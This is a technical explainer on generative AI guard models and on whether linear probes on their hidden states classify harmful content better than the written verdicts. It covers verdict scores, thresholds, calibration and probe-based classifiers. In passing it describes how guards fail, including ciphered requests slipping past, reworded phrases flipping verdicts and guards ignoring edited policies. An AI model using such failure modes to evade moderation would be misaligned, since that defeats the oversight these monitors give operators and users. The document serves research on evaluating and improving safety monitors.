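# When generative guard models underuse their own internal representations

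## Guard models, their verdicts and linear probes

A guard model is a classifier that labels messages in an AI chat system as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It checks what a user has typed or what the assistant is about to send, and the surrounding software then allows or blocks the message. Most guards in wide use are generative guard models, which developers make by fine-tuning a general language model (the backbone) on labelled conversations until it writes its verdict as a word. The model computes many intermediate numbers before it writes that word, and researchers have found cases where a very simple classifier that uses those numbers labels content more accurately than the written verdict does.

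In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) placed their own guard, also called WildGuard, around an open chat model, Tulu-2-dpo-7B, and substituted a refusal whenever the guard flagged the prompt or the answer. Without a guard, the chat model complied with 79.8% of 2,000 harmful requests in disguised wording. With WildGuard, the figure fell to 2.4%, with roughly one extra refusal among 250 harmless prompts. With Llama Guard 2, an earlier guard from Meta, the compliance rate was 53.1%.

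### Moderation as writing a label

Before 2023, developers who wanted such a filter mostly reused tools for moderating online posts, which ran on small models and enforced one fixed policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model and put the policy in its input. Each input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the second. Both words are single tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes), so the probability of the first token also serves as a score.

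Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard, and Inan and colleagues used three quarters of them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. When they tested the same model without fine-tuning, it produced only malformed output, so the fine-tuning had to teach the answer format as well as the policy.

Rao and colleagues built WildGuard by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 86,759 examples to write three verdicts, each on its own line. The first is whether the request is harmful (for example, "Harmful request: yes"), the second is whether the response is a refusal, and the third is whether the response is harmful. Each verdict is the word "yes" or "no" after a fixed phrase.

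Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a similar layout. In the example on its model card, a question about making a bomb yields "Safety: Unsafe" and then "Categories: Violent", and a short script extracts the label by pattern matching. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on more than 1.19 million samples and adding a third label, "Controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Strict mode counts that label as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

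Qwen3Guard is still available in late 2026, as are Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3. Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter model for text and images, pruned from Llama 4 Scout according to NVIDIA's page *llama guard 4 12b*. For the Nemotron model, NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists 23 harm categories and nine languages. The output format has changed little since 2023, and the Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still specifies "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. Writing a label is slow, however, and *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) puts generative guards at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds per message, compared with 35 to 50 for small encoder models.

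### From a prompt to a verdict

In *Tutorial*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LuisVasquezBSC ran a harmless exchange containing an alarming word through Llama Guard 3 8B and printed the result. In the exchange, a user has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux, and an assistant explains the kill command.

Software first pastes the conversation into a template. Meta's template for Llama Guard 3 states the task, lists the hazard categories from violent crimes to elections, and then gives the conversation, followed by the formatting rules. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so whatever the model writes next is its verdict.

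A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a few dozen layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector after layer ℓ is called a hidden state, written h_ℓ. Each vector can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the vectors near the end can reflect both the entire conversation and the instructions.

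The verdict comes from the hidden state at the last position before the label. The model card on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page recommends using the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score. But LuisVasquezBSC noticed that Llama Guard 3 begins its answer with line breaks, so the tutorial appends two newlines to the template and reads the probabilities after them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same mistake in *Unread or Unenforced?*, their study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Reading too early gave them a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. To prevent this, they checked on every run that the two label tokens had nearly all the probability at the chosen position.

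Two operations remain. Call the last layer's hidden state at the verdict position h_L. The model first normalises it. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families this means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries, rms(h_L), and multiplying each entry by a learned scale factor from a vector g:

norm(h_L) = g ⊙ h_L / rms(h_L)

(Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The model then applies the unembedding matrix, which has one row u for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with norm(h_L) is that token's logit, its raw score for being the next token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

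For a guard with two labels, only the difference between two logits matters. That difference is the verdict score:

s(x) = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · norm(h_L)

The value s is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to the probability of "safe". The guard blocks an exchange when s is above 0, meaning that "unsafe" is more probable than "safe". For the Linux exchange, LuisVasquezBSC's code printed a probability of about 0.00004 for "unsafe". If "safe" had nearly all the remaining probability, s was about −10, and the guard passed the exchange by a wide margin.

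The formula shows that the verdict score is itself a linear readout. The direction u_unsafe − u_safe is the same for every input once training has ended. The division by rms(h_L) changes the size of s but never its sign, because a root mean square is positive. So the decision to block depends only on whether

(g ⊙ (u_unsafe − u_safe)) · h_L

is positive. In geometric terms, one flat boundary through the origin of the last layer's space separates what the guard blocks from what it passes. Pretraining shaped the two rows to predict the words "safe" and "unsafe" in ordinary text. Fine-tuning can adjust the rows, and it can adjust the layers underneath so that harmful conversations land on the correct side.

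Anything else the guard has computed about a conversation can affect its choice between the two labels only through this number. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) illustrates how fragile that can be with an example in which moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request could flip the verdict without good reason.

Qwen3Guard has three labels: "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". In strict mode, its operator blocks if either "Unsafe" or "Controversial" has a higher logit than "Safe". In loose mode, the operator blocks only if "Unsafe" has a higher logit than both of the others.

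### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that someone else attaches to the model. It has the same simple form as the verdict score, with fewer constraints:

p(x) = w · h_ℓ + b

The probe can learn any direction w and offset b, and ℓ can be any layer. The guard's own readout must use the last layer, a direction tied to two vocabulary words, and a boundary through the origin.

Training a probe requires a set of labeled prompts. The researcher runs each prompt through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the hidden state at the chosen layer. Logistic regression then fits w and b so that σ(w · h_ℓ + b) is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit usually includes a penalty on large probe weights. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses an L2 penalty, which shrinks all the weights.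 Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, use an L1 penalty, which pushes many of them to zero, and keep the hidden-state entries with the largest remaining weights as "safety neurons".

The penalty alone does not prevent overfitting. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and Zhang and colleagues had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A probe can fit so few examples perfectly, so its score is only meaningful on prompts outside its training set.

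*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses a method that takes less compute than logistic regression. It scores each hidden state along a direction from unsafe towards safe examples, measured from the average training state. A score of zero therefore marks the middle of the training data, but the boundary between safe and unsafe verdicts may lie elsewhere. A probe with a learned offset can put its boundary where the labels change.

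A prompt has one hidden state per token and the probe needs a single vector, so the researcher also has to choose how to pool. Last-token pooling keeps only the state of the final token. Mean pooling averages the states of all T tokens:

h̄_ℓ = (h_ℓ,1 + … + h_ℓ,T) / T

The verdict score is always read from the last token, so the closest match to it is a last-token probe at the verdict position. Some evidence suggests that probes work well near the end of the prompt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* trained probes at 20 positions, from the user's query to the end of the prompt, to predict whether a chat model would go on to refuse or comply. The signal was weak over most of the input and rose sharply near the end. Jiao and colleagues use mean pooling, which does not depend on any one position but can dilute a short passage. Ten harmful tokens in a thousand-token prompt get one per cent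 of the weight in the average, although later tokens may also carry traces of them.

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the hidden state, but the model's output may still fail to reflect it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports an example outside moderation. On causal questions whose correct answer contradicts common sense, a probe reached about 97% accuracy, while the accuracy of the model's written yes-or-no answers stayed near 50%.

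### F1 and AUROC

Comparing a probe with a verdict requires a measure of accuracy, and the two most common measures can give very different results. Suppose a guard gives eight prompts the following verdict scores (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | True label | Score s | Cut at 0 | Cut at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.1 | block | block |
| B | harmful | 0.8 | block | block |
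| C | harmful | −0.6 | pass | block |
| D | harmless | −0.9 | pass | block |
| E | harmful | −1.2 | pass | block |
| F | harmless | −2.0 | pass | pass |
| G | harmless | −2.7 | pass | pass |
| H | harmless | −4.1 | pass | pass |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful prompts that the guard blocks. With the usual cut at 0, the guard blocks A and B, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.67. Lowering the cut to −1.5, without changing anything inside the guard, makes it block all four harmful prompts and one harmless one. Precision drops to 4/5, recall rises to 4/4, and F1 rises to 0.89.

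AUROC does not depend on a cutoff. It is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. Four harmful and four harmless prompts make 16 pairs, and the guard misorders only one (harmful prompt E scores below harmless prompt D), so its AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

Real guards show the same sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues scored the 8B version of Qwen3Guard in its strict and loose modes, which use the same weights but count the "Controversial" label differently. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user requests with fairly permissive labels, F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose. On Aegis, whose labels are stricter, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose. They also found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the guard pass some borderline prompts it would otherwise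 have labeled unsafe. The zero point of the verdict score therefore depends partly on the training mix.

This matters when comparing a guard with a probe. A probe trained on examples from a benchmark fits its offset b to that benchmark's boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, while the guard's threshold is already fixed at 0. The probe can therefore get a higher F1 even if it ranks the prompts no better than the guard does. Comparing AUROC removes that particular advantage.

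Published figures can also differ in which F1 they report and what they treat as the true label. Jiao and colleagues report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the harmless class. In the table above, with the cut at 0, macro F1 is 0.73 and ordinary F1 is 0.67. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* computes AUROC with the model's own verdict as the true label, so a high value means that the hidden state predicts the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

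## What it means for a guard to underuse its representations

In the loosest sense, a guard underuses its representations when a probe on its hidden states labels prompts more accurately than its own verdicts do. Ding and Zhang put the difference in a formula for their causal yes-or-no questions, and the formula works for guards too:

Δ = Acc_probe(ℓ*) − Acc_out

Acc_out is the share of items on which the model's written answer is correct. Acc_probe(ℓ*) is the share on which a linear probe at layer ℓ* is correct. Both are measured on the same items and from the same forward pass (one run of the model over each prompt). *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) calls the difference between the two accuracies the internal–output gap.

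The choice of ℓ* matters because, in a model with 32 layers, the best-scoring layer may do well partly by chance. Ding and Zhang picked the layer on questions whose answers agree with common sense, then measured Δ on questions whose answers contradict it. A guard study can likewise pick the layer on separate validation prompts. The probe and the verdict should also come from the same model (a same-weights comparison), because otherwise Δ includes any difference in performance between the two models.

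### Threshold, direction and location

Suppose a guard judges 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts (the numbers are invented). It flags 350 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones, so it is right on 350 + 475 = 825 prompts, or 82.5%. A probe on its hidden states flags 450 of the harmful prompts and 50 of the harmless ones, so it is right on 90%. The difference in accuracy, Δ, is 7.5 points, which might suggest that the guard fails to use much of what it has computed.

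If we keep the guard's verdict score and change only the cutoff, using separate labelled prompts to choose the new value, the guard flags 440 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its accuracy rises to 89%.

| Classifier | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, cutoff at 0 | 350 | 25 | 82.5% | 80.0 |
| Same verdict score, better cutoff | 440 | 50 | 89.0% | 88.9 |
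| Probe | 450 | 50 | 90.0% | 90.0 |

So a badly placed threshold accounts for 6.5 of the 7.5 points. The remaining point, which may have a deeper cause, is a net difference of ten prompts. If the probe and the adjusted verdict disagree on 40 prompts and the probe is right on 25 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the one-point gap could plausibly disappear in a new sample.

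The leftover point can have two origins. Within the last layer, some direction other than the guard's own may separate harmful from harmless prompts better. Alternatively, the label may be easier to read at another layer or another token. A second probe, restricted to the last layer's state at the verdict position, tells these apart. Call its accuracy A_last, and call the accuracy of the verdict score with the better cutoff A_cut. Then

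Δ = (A_cut − Acc_out) + (A_last − A_cut) + (Acc_probe − A_last)

The bracketed terms are the contributions of threshold, direction and location. If A_last were 89.4%, direction would account for 0.4 points and location for 0.6. The split matters in practice because an operator can move a threshold without access to hidden states, whereas correcting the direction or location requires retraining or a probe.

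Some real guards have a very large threshold component. *Safety Reconstructed* compares 12 existing guards with a new one, LLaDA-Guard, on two scores. The first is F1 at a fixed probability of 0.5, which for a guard with two labels means cutting the verdict score at 0. The second is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a guard ranks items across all cutoffs. On SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with one safe and one unsafe response each, Google's ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of 26.2. Flagging every item in a balanced set would give an F1 of about 67. ShieldGemma's low F1 is therefore mostly due to a cutoff that is in the wrong place for this benchmark.

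The cutoff can also reverse a comparison between guards. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 4B had the best AUPRC of all the guards (90.5) and an F1 of 69.0, while NVIDIA's NemoGuard 8B had an AUPRC of 82.0 and an F1 of 76.8.

LLaDA-Guard lets us compare two scores from the same weights without a probe. It is a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Its usual score compares how well it reconstructs a hidden passage with the label "unsafe" in its input versus the label "safe". The team also used the probability of the verdict word as a score, and got worse results on all five benchmarks they compared. On BeaverTails, another set of prompts and responses, F1 was 8.8 points lower but AUPRC was only 1.9 points lower, which suggests that much of the loss there came from the cutoff. The comparison somewhat favours the reconstruction score, since training optimised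 it.

*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from the safety policies of real platforms, found that guards have much higher precision than recall across its domains. The invented guard above is similar, with 93% precision and 70% recall. A cutoff that is too high would produce this pattern, but so would a guard policy narrower than the benchmark's.

### Why "the information is there" says little

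Saying that the information is present in a guard's hidden states is nearly uninformative. It is still more cautious than saying that the guard knew the answer, which people are tempted to say when Δ is large.

A guard computes its hidden states from the prompt by fixed arithmetic. Write I(Y; X) for the mutual information between prompt X and label Y, which is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality states that computation cannot increase this quantity:

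I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

So no hidden state can contain more information about harmfulness than the prompt does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took this argument further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a critique of research that probes language models for grammar. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences will almost never get identical vectors, ignoring rounding. In principle, then, someone could recover the sentence from the model's vectors, which means the vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

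This proof does not depend on training and applies equally to a guard with random weights, so we cannot use it to distinguish a good guard from a useless one.

A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the label. Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues illustrate how this differs from whether the information is present. They estimated how much the vectors of BERT, a language model, reveal about a word's part of speech, and compared this with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector. A BERT vector determines the word, so in theory it contains at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, because the probes had limited training data and could not extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should study ease of extraction, but left it to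 others to define.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. It starts from a set V of predictors that an observer may use, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after seeing X. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that X brings:

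I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. The coded and decoded texts have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computing power could break the code. But an ordinary reader can predict almost nothing from the coded text and a lot from the decoded one.

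A guard's layers turn a string of tokens, from which no linear classifier could reliably judge intent, into vectors that a flat boundary can separate by intent. A high probe score shows that the layers below the probe have made this conversion.

The definition also clarifies the split between threshold, direction and location. The set of all predictors of the form σ(a·s + b) uses only the verdict score s but can rescale and shift it. A misplaced threshold therefore loses no usable information, because b corrects for it. The set of all linear probes on norm(h_L), the normalised last-layer state, includes every predictor in the first set, because the verdict score is one linear readout of that state. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never raises the entropy.

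With unlimited data, then, a probe on the normalised last layer can never do worse than the adjusted verdict score. Some positive contribution from direction is close to guaranteed, and finding one is weak evidence that fine-tuning went wrong. Its size is what counts. (With few training prompts, overfitting can still make the probe do worse.)

Simple subtraction has a blind spot as well. Suppose the verdict and the probe are each right on 90% of prompts but make their mistakes on different ones. Δ is zero, although the hidden states clearly offer something that the verdict lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation. For a guard, the natural baseline is the verdict score:

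I_V(h → Y | s) = H_V(Y | s) − H_V(Y | s, h)

Hewitt and colleagues used the model's input-layer vector for each word as the baseline in their experiments. They found that part-of-speech information absent from that vector remains readable much deeper in the network than simple subtraction had indicated. They also treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a model represents a property. A linear probe tests whether a flat boundary separates the labels, so if it fails, a curved boundary might still separate them.

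V-information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs. A probe that beats the verdict after training on 100 labelled prompts is stronger evidence that the guard underuses its representations than one that needs 50,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) accounts for this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead uses a measure of information that depends on how much data is available.

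### Decodable, influential, used

Saying that a guard underuses its representations is also a causal claim, which accuracy figures alone cannot support. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about information in a hidden state, and each needs its own test.

**Decodability** means that a probe can predict the label from the hidden state. The test is the probe's accuracy on new prompts, compared with a control such as a probe trained on shuffled labels. Ding and Zhang require more before saying that a model encodes an answer. The probe's output must reverse when they change only the words that reverse the correct answer, and probes built from nonsense prompts or random directions must stay at chance. For a guard, the reversal could be tested with a question about killing a Linux process and the same question about killing a neighbour.

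**Causal influence** means that changing the hidden state changes the verdict. Researchers test for it by editing the hidden state while the guard is running. Steering adds a vector along the probe's direction, ablation removes the component along that direction, and patching copies in the state from a different prompt. Researchers then measure how much the verdict score changes and compare that with the change from a random direction of the same size.

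**Use** means that the guard relied on this information for the verdict it gave. No single intervention is enough to show this. A strong push along the probe's direction may flip a verdict because it disrupts later layers, or because the direction overlaps with another feature that does affect the verdict. A small, specific change would give better evidence. If the guard uses the information, swapping only this component between two matched prompts, while keeping it within its normal range, should swap the verdicts too. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and influence for the judges they studied, and say that they have not shown use. Ding and Zhang's evidence is mixed, because erasing their direction had a large effect on the model's outputs but shifting it did not reliably change the answer.

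Showing underuse in the strict sense requires showing that the label is decodable and that the verdict does not depend on it. A positive Δ establishes the first part. Ablation gives only imperfect evidence for the second, because even if removing the probe's direction leaves the verdicts unchanged, the guard may still be relying on a redundant copy of the same information elsewhere.

### A guard that cannot process the text

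Suppose an attacker writes requests in a cipher that the guard's backbone never learned, and the guard's verdicts are no better than chance. By the argument from Pimentel and colleagues, the hidden states still contain all the information in the ciphered text, including whether the request is harmful. But a linear probe will also score near chance, so Δ is about zero. That seems right, because the guard has no usable information to underuse.

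The result depends on keeping the probe simple. A deep probe trained on a million ciphered examples might learn to break the cipher by itself. Δ would then be large because of what the probe learned rather than what the guard represents. Researchers therefore need to specify the kind of probe they used whenever they report Δ.

A simple linear probe can also mislead. If all the harmful prompts in a test set are in cipher and all the harmless ones are in plain English, the probe can score close to 100% just by detecting the cipher. Adding harmless ciphered prompts would expose this. Without them, researchers could mistake content the guard did not understand, which Zhang and colleagues call unread, for content it understood but let through, which they call unenforced.

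### A guard with a different policy

A benchmark's labels may follow a different policy from the guard's. Suppose 80 of the 500 harmful prompts in the earlier example ask for detailed medical advice, which the benchmark's policy forbids and the guard's allows. The guard passes all 80, and each counts as an error. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels learns to flag them. The mismatch can add as many as 8 points to Δ, even if the guard applies its policy perfectly.

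Such mismatches are common. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* plots the precision and recall of several guards across public benchmarks and finds that policies are inconsistent among both the guards and the datasets, more so for prompts than for responses. The list of forbidden categories also changes between versions of the same guard. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the first Llama Guard had six categories and Llama Guard 3 has 13, and developers trained and tested each version under its own list.

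A mismatch between the guard's policy and the benchmark's can show up as any component of Δ. If the benchmark is only stricter, a lower threshold fixes most of the error. If it forbids different things, no threshold will help, and the error looks like the result of a poor direction. The cleanest check is to relabel the prompts under the guard's policy, or to count only the prompts on which both policies agree.

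Putting the benchmark's policy into the guard's input is unreliable, though it looks easier, because guards do not always follow the policy they are given. *LPG* (2026) took prompts that violated a written rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, did so in 36%. The policy text did matter in all three setups, since removing the entire policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with images, where several models could detect risky pictures but did not consistently change their decision when the policy changed.

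An ordinary probe would not expose this failure, because its training labels all come from one policy. To test whether the hidden states reflect a deleted rule, a researcher would have to train the probe on the same prompts under several policies, with labels that match each policy. If that probe were right where the guard's verdict was wrong, it would be much stronger evidence of underuse than a result from fixed labels.

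### A guard that ranks well but is miscalibrated

A guard is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

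where bin b holds n_b of the N verdicts. For a guard with two labels, the probability of "unsafe" is σ(s).

Poor calibration and a badly placed threshold often occur together, but they are separate faults. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for poor calibration, divides s by a positive constant T. An overconfident guard gets a T above 1, which pulls its probabilities towards one half. This can greatly lower ECE, but it never changes the sign of s, so the verdicts and Δ stay the same. Contextual calibration instead estimates the guard's bias from an input without content and subtracts it from s, which moves the threshold and can change Δ.

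Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Most verdicts from WildGuard and the Llama Guard models they plotted had a confidence above 90%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 with an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can classify well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Contextual calibration worked best for prompts, and temperature scaling worked best for responses.

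Newer figures come from *Safety Reconstructed*, which covers seven benchmarks.

| Guard | Average ECE | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

Error varies more within each row than between guards, and all five guards had their lowest error on the response version of XSTest. Much of the ECE probably reflects how well a guard fits a particular set of labels. The two studies also report different values for the same pairings of guard and benchmark. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation set is 33.8% in the earlier study and 20.6% in the later one, so levels from different papers are hard to compare.

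ECE can also hide very confident mistakes. Log loss rises sharply with such mistakes, and it averaged 1.69 for Llama Guard 4, against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. Giving every item a probability of 50% would produce a log loss of 0.69, so by this measure an operator would be better off ignoring Llama Guard 4's probabilities, even though its verdicts are far better than chance.

Extreme confidence can make it impossible to fix a guard by moving its threshold. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Its probabilities were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so an operator who wants a different trade-off has almost no intermediate scores to work with. When Na limited it to blocking 1% of harmless content, its recall fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. Na's own guard gives a probability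 in a single pass without writing anything, and had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

Training can improve calibration too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be robust to paraphrasing, and ECE on BeaverTails fell by 35 to 40% for the Llama Guard models. *UniGuard* (2026) added a calibration term to a guard's training and tested having the guard decide only high-confidence cases and defer the rest. The researchers tuned the confidence threshold on development data and applied it to unfamiliar kinds of input, where the guard trained without the calibration term decided a much smaller fraction of cases than the guard trained with it. A threshold that suits one kind of input may therefore not suit another. An operator would likewise have to choose the better cutoff in the worked example again for each new source of prompts.

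Probes are not inherently better calibrated than guard models. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both on estimating, from the first ten tokens of a response, how likely the full response was to turn out unsafe. Across three chat models and three datasets, linear probes had an expected calibration error between 45% and 69%, compared with 23% to 42% for Llama Guard 3. Neither was designed for that task, so the figures are only weak evidence about moderating complete texts. They do show that a probe's probabilities, like a guard's, can be badly off when the task changes.

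## Classifiers on hidden states compared with generative guards

Several teams have built moderation classifiers that read a model's hidden states, and some score well above generative guards. These scores are hard to interpret because the classifier and the guard usually differ in other ways too, such as their weights, training data or thresholds. The advantage of reading hidden states is smaller in comparisons that match the two more closely on these points.

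### Same backbone, different training data

Jiao and colleagues used the safety neurons they identified to build a classifier called SIREN. Their main experiments compare SIREN, applied to the hidden states of a general model, with a guard built from that same model. For example, they compare SIREN on Qwen3 4B with Qwen3Guard 4B.

SIREN starts from the L1-penalised, mean-pooled probes described earlier, one for each layer of the frozen backbone. The probes use the activations of the feed-forward networks inside the layers as well as the hidden states.

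To choose the safety neurons, the researchers divide the absolute size of each weight by the layer's total, then keep the entries with the largest shares until the running sum passes a threshold η, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If four entries had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an η of 0.6 would keep the first two. In Llama 3.2 1B, an η of 0.6 keeps 571 of 32,706 entries, and an η of 0.9 keeps 4,214.

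Each layer also gets a weight, which depends on the F1 of its probe on validation data:

α_ℓ = (f_ℓ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f_ℓ is the F1 for layer ℓ, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. If the worst probe scored 70, the best 79 and another 75, their layers would get weights of 0, 1 and 0.56, so the worst layer would contribute nothing. SIREN multiplies the selected entries by their layer's weight and joins them into one vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with two or three hidden layers, learns to classify that vector. On Qwen3 4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters and takes six GPU hours to train.

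Averaged over seven benchmarks, SIREN had a higher macro F1 than the guard in all four pairings.

| Backbone | SIREN | Guard | Guard's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 81.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | Llama Guard 3 1B | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0 | 9.3 |

The pairing controls for the backbone but not for the training data. SIREN learned from 236,528 examples in the training splits of the same seven benchmarks, while the guards learned from data that Qwen and Meta had labelled under their own policies. Where a benchmark's definition of harmful content differs from a guard's, SIREN learned from thousands of examples labelled under the benchmark's definition, and the guard may have learned from none.

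Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much this helps in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. They trained the same classifier on the hidden states of an instruction-tuned Llama 8B three times, using a different dataset each time, and tested each version on all three datasets. One was WildGuardMix, which WildGuard's developers made for their guard. The figures are F1 scores.

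| Training data | Tested on Aegis | Tested on ToxicChat | Tested on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.1 | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| ToxicChat | 71.0 | 83.7 | 77.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 85.1 | 69.2 | 88.0 |

Every row uses the same backbone and method, but a classifier trained on a benchmark's own training split beat the better of the other two classifiers by 5 points on Aegis, 15 on ToxicChat and 11 on WildGuardMix. Pooling the three datasets, which is closer to what Jiao and colleagues did, kept much of this benefit, with scores of 87.9, 77.6 and 88.4. SIREN leads Qwen3Guard by only 3 to 4 points, so a training data advantage of this size could account for the entire lead.

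Qwen3Guard beat SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix at both sizes. SIREN's largest wins over Qwen3Guard came on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, by 15.4 points at 0.6B and 12.9 at 4B. Without that benchmark, SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard falls by about half, to 2.0 points at 0.6B and 1.7 at 4B. SIREN trained on 1,344 examples from the benchmark, exactly 80% of the 1,680 prompts that Chrabąszcz and colleagues list for it. Jiao and colleagues seem to have created this training split themselves, so no other developer would have had it.

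Thresholds also complicate the Qwen3Guard rows. Jiao and colleagues say that they followed the official evaluation pipeline, but not whether they used strict or loose mode. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4B guard averages 85.6 on seven prompt benchmarks in strict mode, and 89.3 with the better mode chosen for each benchmark. Moving this one boundary therefore adds 3.7 points, about as much as SIREN's whole lead, although the benchmarks and the F1 differ slightly from those in Jiao and colleagues' table.

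The lead over Llama Guard 3 is too large to dismiss this easily, and part of it probably comes from the guard rather than the test. But a guard policy narrower than the benchmark's would also produce a large gap, and the 1B guard's errors fit that explanation. On BeaverTails, its precision was 90% and its recall was 54%, so it was usually right when it flagged something but let through nearly half of what the benchmark calls harmful.

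### What a single layer of the backbone gives

SIREN combines dozens of layers and passes them through a nonlinear network, so its final score isn't that of a linear probe. Jiao and colleagues report that the best single-layer probes on Qwen3 4B, which were in the middle layers, reached an average F1 of about 79, about 4 points below Qwen3Guard 4B.

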